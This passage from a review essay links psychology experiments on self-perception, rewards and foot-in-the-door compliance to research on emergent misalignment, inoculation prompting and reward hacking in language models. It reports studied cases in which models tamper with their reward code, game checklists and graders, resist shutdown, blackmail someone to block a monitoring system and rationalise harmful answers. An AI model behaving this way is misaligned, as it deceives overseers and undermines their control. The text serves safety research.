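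Shared directions in a model's activations partly explain why training at one level spreads to others. Wu and colleagues trained a model on questions about immediate thoughts and measured the average change in its activations on those questions. Adding this change to the activations of a model without that training shifted its choices at the other levels by 30 to 60 per cent as much as training did. That is a large effect for a single direction, but much of the spread remains unexplained.

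### From "I am incapable" to "I don't know"

The beliefs also changed answers to questions that had nothing to do with feelings. Wu and colleagues added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both the "incapable" and the "capable" version of a model answered correctly without that option. The incapable versions gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the capable versions did. In Qwen3-8B, the average was 20.3 per cent for the incapable version and 3.6 per cent for the capable one.

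The incapable versions knew as much as the capable ones, since the two answered almost equally many questions correctly without the extra option. They also hadn't picked up the phrase "I don't know" from the training data, since it occurred in only 4 of the 343 incapable replies. It occurred in 5 of the worthless replies, yet training on those had a smaller effect on these questions. However, both models were trained, so some of the gap may come from the capable version becoming more likely to answer.

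Wu and colleagues had predicted which pair of beliefs would most affect each task. Two predictions held in all five sets of models they tested: the one about "I don't know", and one that models trained to believe they were worthless would be less likely to state a need of their own. Other predictions failed. Models with positive beliefs accepted unfair divisions in a negotiation more often, the opposite of what the theory predicted, and no belief made models more likely to conform to a user's wrong answer.

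Describing the belief in the prompt, without any training, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so context alone can produce much of the effect of training. Both failures were in Qwen3-8B, where training raised the probability of "I don't know" by 15.8 points and no prompt raised it by more than 2.2.

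## When an outside reason explains the act

If the station pays a passenger to carry prams, she learns little about her own helpfulness from carrying one. In the early 1970s, the social psychologist Harold Kelley described a general principle that he called discounting. People give less weight to one possible cause of an act when another plausible cause is also present. Usually the cause they discount is the actor's character, and the other cause is a payment, an order or a threat. Bem's theory applies the same reasoning to the twenty-dollar men at Stanford, since their pay was reason enough to praise the dull tasks.

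### Children who drew for a prize

Discounting predicts that people who are paid to do something they already enjoy may conclude that they do it for the pay, and then do it less once the pay stops. Psychologists call this overjustification, because the person has more reasons for the act than they need to do it.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested whether expecting a reward would reduce children's interest in an activity they already enjoyed in *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973). They chose 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player Award", a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon, for drawing. Others received the same award afterwards as a surprise, and the rest received nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens appeared in the classroom during free play, with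 no award on offer. The children who had been promised the award spent 8.6 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 per cent for the surprise group. The surprise group matters most because these children got the same certificate, but it could not have been their reason for drawing.

Psychologists argued for years about whether rewards generally have this effect. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found that rewards did not reduce interest overall. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that such averages mixed interesting tasks with dull ones, in which people have no interest to lose. Their 1999 review of 128 experiments found that people later chose an activity less often if they had been promised a reward for doing it (d = −0.40), for finishing it (−0.36) or for doing it well (−0.28).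 Praise had the opposite effect (0.33). In 2001, Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied that only certain rewards reduced interest, and that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. But both sides accept that people do an enjoyable activity less afterwards if they were promised a tangible reward simply for doing it, as in the drawing experiment.

Discounting may not be why rewards reduce interest. Deci and Ryan think rewards do so because they feel controlling. The reward for simply doing a task also lowered people's stated interest (−0.15) much less than their later choice of the task, which is hard to explain with a theory about how people describe themselves. The children were also three to five years old. In 1975 Michael Smith found that kindergarten children did not reliably discount when they judged why another child had played with a toy, so it is doubtful that younger children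 did so when judging themselves.

### A coder and a teacher

Bayes' rule shows how much an outside reason should matter. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a certain coder doesn't care about causing harm. A careless coder hands over insecure code 60 per cent of the time, and a careful one 5 per cent of the time. If the coder hands over insecure code that nobody asked for, the odds of carelessness rise from 5/95 to

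5/95 × 0.60/0.05 = 0.63

which is a probability of 39 per cent. Now suppose a teacher had asked for insecure code to show to a class. A careless coder would supply it 90 per cent of the time and a careful one 85 per cent. The odds become

5/95 × 0.90/0.85 = 0.056

or 5.3 per cent, so the onlooker has learned almost nothing. The table continues the calculation, treating the examples as independent.

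| Examples of insecure code | Nobody asked for it | A teacher asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 88% | 5.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 94% |

The teacher's request explains each example almost completely, but each example is still slight evidence of carelessness, and that evidence adds up. On these figures, about 43 requested examples count for as much as one that nobody requested. Vaugrante and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code, which would be enough to make the onlooker certain of carelessness even if the teacher had requested them all. If training accumulates evidence like this, a request should only delay the change in the model's character, and the bad character should spread to all its behaviour as training continues.

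The examples may not be independent, though. A coder who has agreed to help one teacher will probably supply the hundredth file as readily as the first, so the later files add very little evidence and the probability stays near 5 per cent. Careful coders may also help teachers more readily than careless ones do, in which case each requested example would be slight evidence of care.

### The educational control

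*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with insecure code that first revealed emergent misalignment. In the main training data, users asked for help with code and the assistant gave them insecure code without warning. In the educational control, the assistant's replies were the same, but users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a course on secure programming. Models trained on this control did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request explained the insecure code without assuming bad intentions.

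Because the replies were identical, the bad code itself can't have made the other models misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that the excused models also learned to write such code, about as often as models trained without the excuse. Discounting predicts this, since a coder who supplies insecure code on request has still shown that he will write it, but the request removes the reason to think him malicious.

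### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues turned the excuse into a general method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leave it out when they use the model. In one simple test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without the instruction, though it still often wrote in capitals.

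They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three sets of training data that cause emergent misalignment. In all three cases, misalignment under ordinary prompts fell almost to zero, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One of the sets contained only harmless odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The content of the instruction mattered, since a prompt about the model's tendency to write code with subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention the errors had no effect.

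Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the idea at about the same time, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Qwen model on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the prompt. With two of their four instructions to cheat, the model later solved more problems correctly than before training, although every training example was a cheat. Instructions about something else, such as not writing in C#, worked much worse.

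In another of their experiments, users proposed correct answers to maths problems, and the model learned to praise them and agree. This also taught it to agree with wrong answers. When the training prompts asked for praise, the model later praised users less but still agreed with their mistakes. This also fits discounting, because the request explained the praise but not the agreement.

Anthropic has applied the method to reinforcement learning. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to reward hack, getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding an instruction that permitted the hacking reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and that Anthropic has begun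 to use the technique when training Claude.

The resemblance to overjustification is weaker. The children already liked drawing, and the promised award roughly halved the time they spent on it. Inoculation mostly prevents a model from acquiring a trait and has much less effect on a trait it already has. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) first trained a Qwen model until it scored 34.3 out of 100 for "evil" replies. Further training on evil replies, with an instruction asking for them, lowered the score by only 8.7 points on average.

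### Discounting or less surprise

Inoculation may work without the model making anything like a judgement of character. An instruction to write insecure code makes such code less surprising, and training pushes up the logit of a token in an example only in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Tan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which a less surprising example puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour, though they also write of "explaining away" malign intent.

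The two explanations often agree, because a reason that would lead anyone to do something also makes the act unsurprising. But they predict different amounts of protection. In the coder example, the overall probability of insecure code is about 0.08 without the teacher and 0.85 with her. If we treat the code as a single token, the push falls about sixfold, from 0.92 to 0.15. The evidence about the coder's character, measured by the log likelihood ratio, falls 43-fold.

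Wichers and colleagues give a formula that fits the simpler explanation. For any trait that a judge can score,

new level = old level + k × (level in the examples − level the instruction produces before training)

where the old and new levels are the model's scores without the instruction, and k is how much of the learning carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose an untrained model scores 30 for brevity, the training examples score 80, and k is 1. If an instruction to be brief already brings the untrained model to 70, training under that instruction has only 10 points left to teach, and the model ends at 40 instead of 80. An instruction that brings it to 90 would leave it at 20, less brief than before.

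They tested this on GPT-4.1 mini with eight traits and four combinations of training data and instruction. The estimates of k were consistently close to 1, and brevity did overshoot in one case. The formula also explains why an instruction to be playful stopped the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, when it was meant to block only playfulness. This probably happened because playful replies tend to be empathetic too.

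Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive a similar result for training on preferences. They treat the reward for a reply as a sum of terms, one for each trait that people seem to prefer. If an instruction already raises the probability of replies with the unwanted trait enough, training no longer has to supply that term and teaches only the rest. They describe this as attributing the trait to the context, but their algebra uses only probabilities. On this account, discounting and reduced surprise both describe subtracting the term that the instruction already supplies.

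The evidence on surprise is mixed. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. Tan and colleagues found an even clearer case in models that pick up a liking for owls from lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. An instruction to hate owls prevented this just as effectively as an instruction to love them. The instruction to hate owls is a poor explanation for owl-loving behaviour, but it does make anything connected with the word "owl" more likely.

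Other results suggest that the reason matters. In the maths experiment, most instructions that stated the user's answer was correct reduced sycophancy, while instructions to say it was correct worked poorly. Three instructions made the untrained model very sycophantic and still gave little protection. Agreeing with a correct answer isn't sycophantic, so stating that the answer is correct gives the model a better excuse than ordering it to say so. But changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" also made the instruction much less effective, which no theory of excuses would predict.

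Surprise alone also doesn't easily explain the educational control. The users asked for insecure code, which should have made that code less surprising and therefore harder to learn. Yet the models learned to write it without becoming malicious. One possible explanation is that thousands of weak training updates are enough to teach a coding habit but not to change the models' character.

Grant and colleagues trained a Qwen model on evil replies, with and without instructions to be evil. Before training, they measured surprise directly, as the model's average loss per token on those replies.

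| | Average loss on the evil replies | "Evil" score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.703 | 91.9 |
| Instructions to be evil | 3.358 | 31.5 |
| Neutral instructions | 3.831 | about 87 |

The useful instructions did reduce the surprise, as the simpler explanation requires, but the loss fell by only 9 per cent while the evil score fell by two-thirds. The drop in loss could be concentrated in the few words that make a reply evil, which the average would hide, and Grant and colleagues leave that question open.

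They also tested a related defence, which adds the direction for "evil" to the model's activations during training instead of adding a prompt. At the strength they mainly used, this raised the loss to 3.968 and still protected the model well. A defence of this kind can therefore work without reducing surprise.

Inoculation also doesn't seem to work by cancelling the push towards evil in the model's activations. The instructions brought the part of the gradient along the "evil" direction close to zero. But when the researchers removed that part altogether, without the instructions, the model became almost as evil as before (89.6 compared with 90.0). Inoculated models stayed protected whether or not the researchers removed it. Grant and colleagues conclude that inoculation still lacks a complete explanation.

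### When the misbehaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues retested the educational control with prompts that resembled its training data. They added a note to ordinary questions, such as ones about gender roles, saying that the user was preparing class materials and that the request was for legitimate purposes only. GPT-4.1 models trained on the control gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time with this note and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code gave almost none in either case. The effect barely appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

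They call this conditional misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt shares features with the training data. This leakage differs from the kind that the coder calculation predicts. An onlooker who slowly became convinced that the coder was careless would expect carelessness everywhere, but these models behave well under ordinary prompts and badly when a prompt resembles the class setting. The misbehaviour is also much broader than the training would justify, since a coder who writes flawed examples for a teacher gives nobody a reason to expect sexist remarks from that coder whenever someone mentions teaching.

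Inoculated models show the same pattern, often more strongly. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with an instruction to be malicious and evil. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with that instruction. Obedience could explain some of that, because the instruction asks for malice, but it can't explain results with harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misalignment in inoculated GPT-4.1 models, though not in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

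Even an instruction that means the opposite of the one used in training can bring the behaviour back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format used for those 90 answers, the model said it was Hitler 31 per cent of the time. They then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that instruction, seven of them said they were Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time, but with it the rate was close to 100 per cent. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also raised the rate substantially, although results varied widely between models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that negating instructions built around an invented word often still produced misaligned behaviour.

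So the trigger depends on more than what the instruction means. Kwon and colleagues measured how similar each test prompt was to the training instruction, both in its text and in the activations the model produced just before replying. In the smaller of their two models, similarity in activations predicted which prompts would bring back misalignment better than similarity in text did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for activations and 0.67 for text. For a model trained to write in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text. Kwon and colleagues have not shown that the similar activations cause the behaviour.

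The amount of leakage depends on how well the instruction explains the training answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to give them. When tested on other questions under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. The instruction already made GPT-4.1's own answers likely, so there was less for the model to learn from them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 6.3 per cent after training on answers alone and 3.1 per cent after training on the same answers with the reasoning behind them. That reasoning often included an explicit excuse, such as that the user wanted an incorrect answer.

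### An excuse or a cue

Conditional misalignment suggests that inoculated models partly learn a rule about when to misbehave. If every bad example comes after the same instruction, a model can fit the data by behaving badly after that instruction and behaving as it did before in other contexts. It would then look well behaved in any test that left out the instruction.

Varying the wording of an instruction helps to separate cue learning from discounting. A teacher's excuse is just as good if she phrases it in three different ways, but a cue is easier to learn if it never changes. Grant and colleagues trained models on sycophantic replies, and without protection the models scored 94.1 for sycophancy. A single fixed instruction reduced this to 5.6 on average, while drawing at random from three instructions reduced it only to 41.1. Much of the benefit of a fixed instruction therefore seems to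 come from using the same words every time.

But a cue alone was not enough in Grant and colleagues' experiments. A single neutral or random sentence, repeated throughout training, left at least 95 per cent of the evil trait in place. Irrelevant fixed prompts do suppress a trait in some other set-ups, so the share of the benefit that comes from learning to tie the trait to a prompt probably varies with the data and the model. The educational control is better evidence for discounting than most inoculation experiments, because its users worded their reasons in many different ways and the protection under ordinary prompts still held.

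*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes narrowing the condition by using the inoculation instruction only for examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, short unrelated statements, and negations of the instruction. The training data then includes good behaviour after "do not be sycophantic" as well as bad behaviour after "be sycophantic", so the words the two instructions share no longer reliably indicate that the model should misbehave.

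The drawing experiment leaves a similar question open. The children may have decided that they didn't much like drawing, or they may have learned that drawing was something to do when there was an award. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett measured the children's later interest only in free play with no award on offer, where both explanations predict less drawing.

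## Small commitments that lead to larger ones

If the woman at the station now thinks of herself as helpful, she should be more willing to help the next stranger, even if it takes more effort than helping with a pram. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested a prediction of this kind in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), a year before Bem published his theory. They called the result the foot-in-the-door effect, after the salesman who gets one foot inside before he starts to sell.

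Their first experiment used 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. A caller from a consumers' group asked each woman to let five or six men spend two hours in her home listing every household product she owned, with permission to go through her cupboards. One group had never heard from him before. He had called the others three days earlier, when he asked one group some short questions about soap, asked another only whether they would be willing to answer such questions, and described his organisation to a third without requesting anything. He failed to reach 12 women a second time, which left 36 in each of the four groups.

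| What the caller had done three days earlier | Agreed to the two-hour visit |
|---|---|
| Asked questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Asked only whether she would answer questions | 33.3% |
| Described his organisation | 27.8% |
| Nothing | 22.2% |

Knowing the caller made little difference by itself, since the difference between 27.8 and 22.2 per cent was only two women. But both requests concerned household products and came from the same man, so the women might simply have become interested in his survey.

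In the second experiment, researchers went door to door, making one of four small requests. They asked each person either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, and the subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later a different person, apparently from a different organisation, asked them to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign in their front garden. A photograph showed the badly lettered sign hiding much of a house.

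| First request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| Small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |
| None | 17% |

The petition about California's beauty differed from the large sign in both subject and task, yet people who had first received the petition request agreed to the sign almost three times as often as people who had received no earlier request. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees to a small request may become, in his own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of ...". The groups were small, however, and the 47 per cent who agreed after the petition request were 9 people out of 19.

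### A smaller effect than the original

Later experiments found much smaller effects. In 1983 Arthur Beaman and colleagues reviewed 15 years of research and reported that nearly half the studies had found no effect or one in the wrong direction. A year later James Dillard and colleagues, in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, put the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. That is roughly equivalent to 58 per cent of people agreeing after the small request and 41 per cent agreeing without it. The corresponding correlations are 0.32 for the soap questions and 0.59 for the two safe-driving signs.

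Dillard and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door technique needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or a public campaign. Offering an incentive for the first request affected compliance with the second, but the delay between them did not. In 1999 Jerry Burger reviewed the experiments again and concluded that a first request sets off several processes at once, some of which reduce compliance. For instance, people may resent a second request if it comes immediately from the same person.

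The comparison also has to include everyone who received the first request. People who sign a petition are probably more obliging than people who refuse, so an experimenter who followed up only the signers would find more compliance even if signing hadn't changed anyone.

### Does the self-view carry it?

Mark Snyder and Michael Cunningham tested the self-perception explanation by telephone in *To comply or not comply* (1975). They asked 30 people to answer 8 questions, which almost anyone would do, and 32 others to answer 50, which almost nobody would. Later, a caller for a different organisation asked both groups to answer 30 questions. If people judge themselves by how they responded to the first request, the first group should see themselves as obliging and the second as unobliging. The first group did agree more often than people who had received no earlier call, and the second group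 agreed less often.

Bem's theory predicts this, but the people called may have learned about surveys rather than about themselves. Someone who has answered 8 easy questions has learned that such calls are short and harmless, while someone who has just refused to answer 50 has learned that they are a nuisance. Robert Rittle found evidence for this kind of explanation in 1981. People who had already helped saw helping as less unpleasant, but they did not see themselves as more helpful.

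A wish to look consistent to others can't easily explain the sign experiment, because the second visitor had no apparent way of knowing about the first request. People might still want to be consistent in their own eyes. Rosanna Guadagno, Robert Cialdini and colleagues reported in 2001 that people who scored high on a questionnaire about valuing consistency showed the usual effect, helping more after an initial favour, while low scorers sometimes helped less. This suggests that wanting to be consistent contributes to the effect, though it doesn't show that anyone's view of themselves changed.

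The most direct test is to measure how people see themselves. Donald Gorassini and James Olson did this in 1995 and found that conditions that made people see themselves as more helpful did not make them correspondingly more likely to agree to the larger request. If a changed self-view were the main cause, agreement should have risen with it.

Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked some students to sign a letter to the president about aid for the homeless, and a few days later asked them to help with a food drive. Students with a clear idea of who they were showed the usual foot-in-the-door effect. This fits poorly with Bem's view that people rely on their behaviour when their inner cues are weak, though someone with a clear view of themselves in general may still be unsure how much they care about the homeless.

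The results on incentives and delay fit self-perception better. People should discount a favour they were paid for, and so learn less about themselves from it. A new self-view could also last through a delay of several days, although a lesson about what callers want would last just as well. A changed self-view may explain part of this small effect, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it.

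### When a good deed loosens later conduct

Good deeds can also seem to have the opposite effect. In 2001 Benoît Monin and Dale Miller found that people who had just had a chance to reject sexist statements were more willing to say that a job suited a man better. Psychologists call this moral licensing, meaning that people feel freer to act badly after they have acted well. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues had 46 students write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words, and then offered them a chance to give to charity. Students who used flattering words gave $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 for those who used neutral words and $5.30 for those who used unflattering ones.

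Irene Blanken and colleagues tried three times to repeat results from that research and failed each time. Their review of 91 studies nevertheless found an average d of 0.31. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott then corrected the published average for unsuccessful studies that were probably missing from it. One method gave a d of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which would mean no licensing. Jan Urban and colleagues also ran three replications of a well-known claim that buying environmentally friendly products makes people cheat, and none supported it.

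Researchers have proposed several rules for when a good deed leads to more good deeds and when it licenses bad ones. Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues found that good deeds led to further ones if they required a sacrifice but not otherwise, perhaps because people learn something about their values only when they give something up. Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz found that thinking about a good deed in abstract terms encouraged people to be consistent, while thinking about its concrete details licensed bad behavior. But signing a petition requires almost no sacrifice and is quite concrete, so both rules suggest that Freedman and Fraser's small requests should have reduced compliance.

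Bem's theory can't explain licensing, because in the Bayes formula for the pram, a good deed can only raise the probability of being a good person or leave it unchanged. Explaining licensing requires something more, such as moral credit that people can use up. If that credit is mostly reputation, it should depend on who is watching, and a meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues found stronger licensing when other people could observe the participants. Both effects are so small and so sensitive to circumstances that we can't predict much from a minor good deed about what someone will do next.

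### From gaming a checklist to rewriting the reward

Within a single conversation, a model is sometimes more likely to comply with a request after smaller, related ones, but this effect comes from the context. The closest counterpart in training is a progression from mild reward hacking to worse behavior.

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic built such a sequence in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model to agree with users about politics, then to flatter them, and then to alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally they gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which they had never trained it to change. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that neither retraining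 the model to stop gaming nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering, and that such an artificial sequence may never arise in ordinary training.

Later research found that minor cheating can lead to other bad behavior even without the sequence. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless tricks, such as filling a thank-you note with words like "grateful" because the grader counted them. After this training, some of GPT-4.1's replies contained fantasies of dictatorship or attempts to avoid being shut down, which had nothing to do with grading.

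Reinforcement learning can have similar effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. As the model cheated more, it also became more willing to blackmail someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, misalignment did not rise in this way. Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a much larger model trained on 80 hackable environments that the company had used in production. In simulations, this model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward, though the researchers found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage.

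Jose and Stastny's experiment also bears on whether misalignment spreads through a model's view of itself. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find flaws. These models then spoke well of hacking and approved of their own hacks, but they ended up more misaligned, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this training. This counts against the idea that misalignment spread through a conclusion such as "I am the sort of model that cheats", since a model that saw nothing wrong in cheating should then have been protected. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and misalignment. Such an association could spread bad behaviour whatever the model says about itself.

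Training a model to have a good character beforehand did not prevent the first step either. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a short constitution with rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the models with character training gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the model without it, but after 120 steps the rates were about the same. The delay did not come from the rule against harm, since a version whose constitution left out that rule was slowed about as much.

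The models with character training differed more in how they reasoned. 92 per cent of their harmful answers followed reasoning that their rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. This looks like the trivialisation in Festinger's theory, in which people settle a conflict by deciding that it hardly matters, but reinforcement learning could also produce it, because it strengthens whatever reasoning comes before a rewarded answer. A model trained to consult its rules will usually write about them first, and only the attempts that conclude the rules don't apply end in a harmful answer and a reward.

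### What order would show

Mild and serious hacks both exploit the gap between a score and its purpose, and in Denison's sequence, editing a checklist is close to editing the reward code. This overlap alone could mean that training on one makes the other more likely. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacking learned in a simple number game carried over to ordinary programming tasks, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hacking rose from 3 to 38 per cent.

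Foot-in-the-door makes a prediction that overlap does not. The same examples should lead to worse conduct when the mild ones come first. Take a mild hack A, a moderate hack B and a serious act C that is never in the training data. In the notation used earlier for small training steps, one step on each of A and B changes the log-probability of C by about

η × [g(A) + g(B)] · g(C)

and the sum is the same in either order. Order enters only at the next level of precision, because the first step moves the weights before the second gradient is calculated. Training on A and then B, rather than B and then A, makes a difference of about

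η² × [H(B)g(A) − H(A)g(B)] · g(C)

where H(A) is the table of second derivatives that describes how g(A) changes as the weights move. This difference can have either sign. It can also add up over thousands of steps, so an effect of order is not enough to establish anything like a self-view.

Experiments confirm that the order of training examples matters even in networks that have no self to describe. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) reports that early training on randomly labelled images affected how well small image classifiers later learned the real task. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) reports that language models behaved differently when trained on the same contradictory examples in a different order. The differences were about five times as large when the size of the training steps stayed constant as when it shrank towards the end.

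*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) comes closest to testing this with reward hacking, although it varied the difficulty of the problems rather than the seriousness of the hacks. The researchers recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with a loophole, such as letting the model write its own tests, and noted when at least half of the model's attempts were hacks. Models tended to reach that point sooner when the easy problems came first. Orderings chosen with the help of a simulator delayed it by 97 per cent on average compared with four standard orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that honest solutions to hard problems are rare, so hacks compete with fewer of them once the hard problems are bunched at the end. Models that hacked more before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner, though one would expect them to if early small offences were the main cause.

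In reinforcement learning, a gradual sequence also matters because training can reward only what a model actually tries. After Denison's sequence, the model tampered with its reward about once in 730 trials, so a training run with 3,200 attempts would contain about four acts of tampering to reward. The model without the sequence never tampered in 100,000 trials, so a run of that size would probably contain none. Mild gaming can therefore lead to serious gaming by making it frequent enough to reinforce. This reason does not apply to the housewives in Palo Alto, because the caller proposed the home inspection to them.

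There is more evidence on good training that follows bad, though it is about undoing damage. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on harmless conversations. The models' misalignment faded on ordinary questions but persisted when the prompt mentioned coding. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of bad and good training. The apparently rapid recovery mostly disappeared once they controlled for reply length, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding that about a hundred good examples are enough to restore a misaligned model.

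A proper test of foot-in-the-door would fine-tune copies of a model on the same mild, moderate and fairly serious hacks in rising, falling or shuffled order of severity, then measure a still more serious act that none of the copies had practised. Supplying the examples would remove the advantage of discovering hacks gradually. Rising order ends on the worst examples, which might matter only because they are the most recent, so every copy would need the same final block of training. If rising order still produced the worst conduct, the researchers could repeat the experiment with the mild hacks attributed to another model. A changed self-view should then have much less effect, but practice with the hacks would still carry over.

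## Identity labels and human behaviour

In a labelling experiment, someone tells people what kind of person they are, whereas people in the foot-in-the-door experiments had to infer this from their own actions. If people then act to fit the label, a description of themselves has changed their behaviour. Developers hope for the same effect when they train a model on an account of its own character.

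### Labels given after an act

Kraut (1973), in *Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity*, tested identity labels on doorsteps in New Haven, Connecticut. A woman collecting for the Heart Association told some of the people who gave, chosen at random, "You are a generous person." When people refused, she told some of them that she was leaving a leaflet with everyone, even "people like you who are uncharitable". The others received the leaflet without comment on their character. One to two weeks later, a man who didn't know what she had said came to collect for multiple sclerosis.

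| At the first visit | People | Average gift at the second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Gave, called generous | 37 | $0.70 |
| Gave, no label | 62 | $0.41 |
| Refused, called uncharitable | 27 | $0.23 |
| Refused, no label | 27 | $0.33 |

Donors called generous gave significantly more than other donors. The difference between the two groups of refusers could easily be due to chance. Kraut suggests that people may have rejected the insult, or that refusers gave too little anyway for it to lower their gifts much.

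The result for donors also has a weakness, because the second collector missed 38 per cent of the donors called generous and 17 per cent of the others. Among those he reached, 62 per cent of the labelled donors and 47 per cent of the unlabelled ones gave again. If everyone he missed would have refused, the figures would have been about 38 and 39 per cent, and the label would have made no difference to how many people gave. That assumption is extreme, since most of them were probably just out, but it shows how much the result depends on the people he missed.

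Kraut's unlabelled groups are also relevant to self-perception theory. Among people who were told nothing about their character, donors gave only eight cents more to the second charity than refusers. Kraut concluded that people infer their character from their actions only when something unusual draws their attention to those actions. On this view, the label may have worked by making donors notice that they had given.

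Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, compared a label with an instruction. One group of fifth graders heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy, another heard that they should be, and a third heard neither. Telling children they were tidy did considerably more to stop them littering and get them to clean up after others. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the same research, shows that second graders who kept hearing that they were good at maths improved more at it than the comparison groups. The final tests took place several weeks after the first.

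The psychology blog Persuasion and Influence (2014) quotes the researchers' explanation that persuasion does not "tap the internal self-concept of the target". But "you should be tidy" also implies that the children are not tidy now, and the instruction may have done worse partly because of that unflattering label.

Neither experiment shows that the label changed how people saw themselves. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, measured self-views as well as behaviour. People who were paid a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness saw themselves as less altruistic than unpaid signers did, and fewer of them agreed two days later to work on a food drive. Telling signers that they were helpful had the opposite effect. Self-view and behaviour changed together, as we would expect if one causes the other, but the payment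 and the label could also have affected each separately.

### Being a voter

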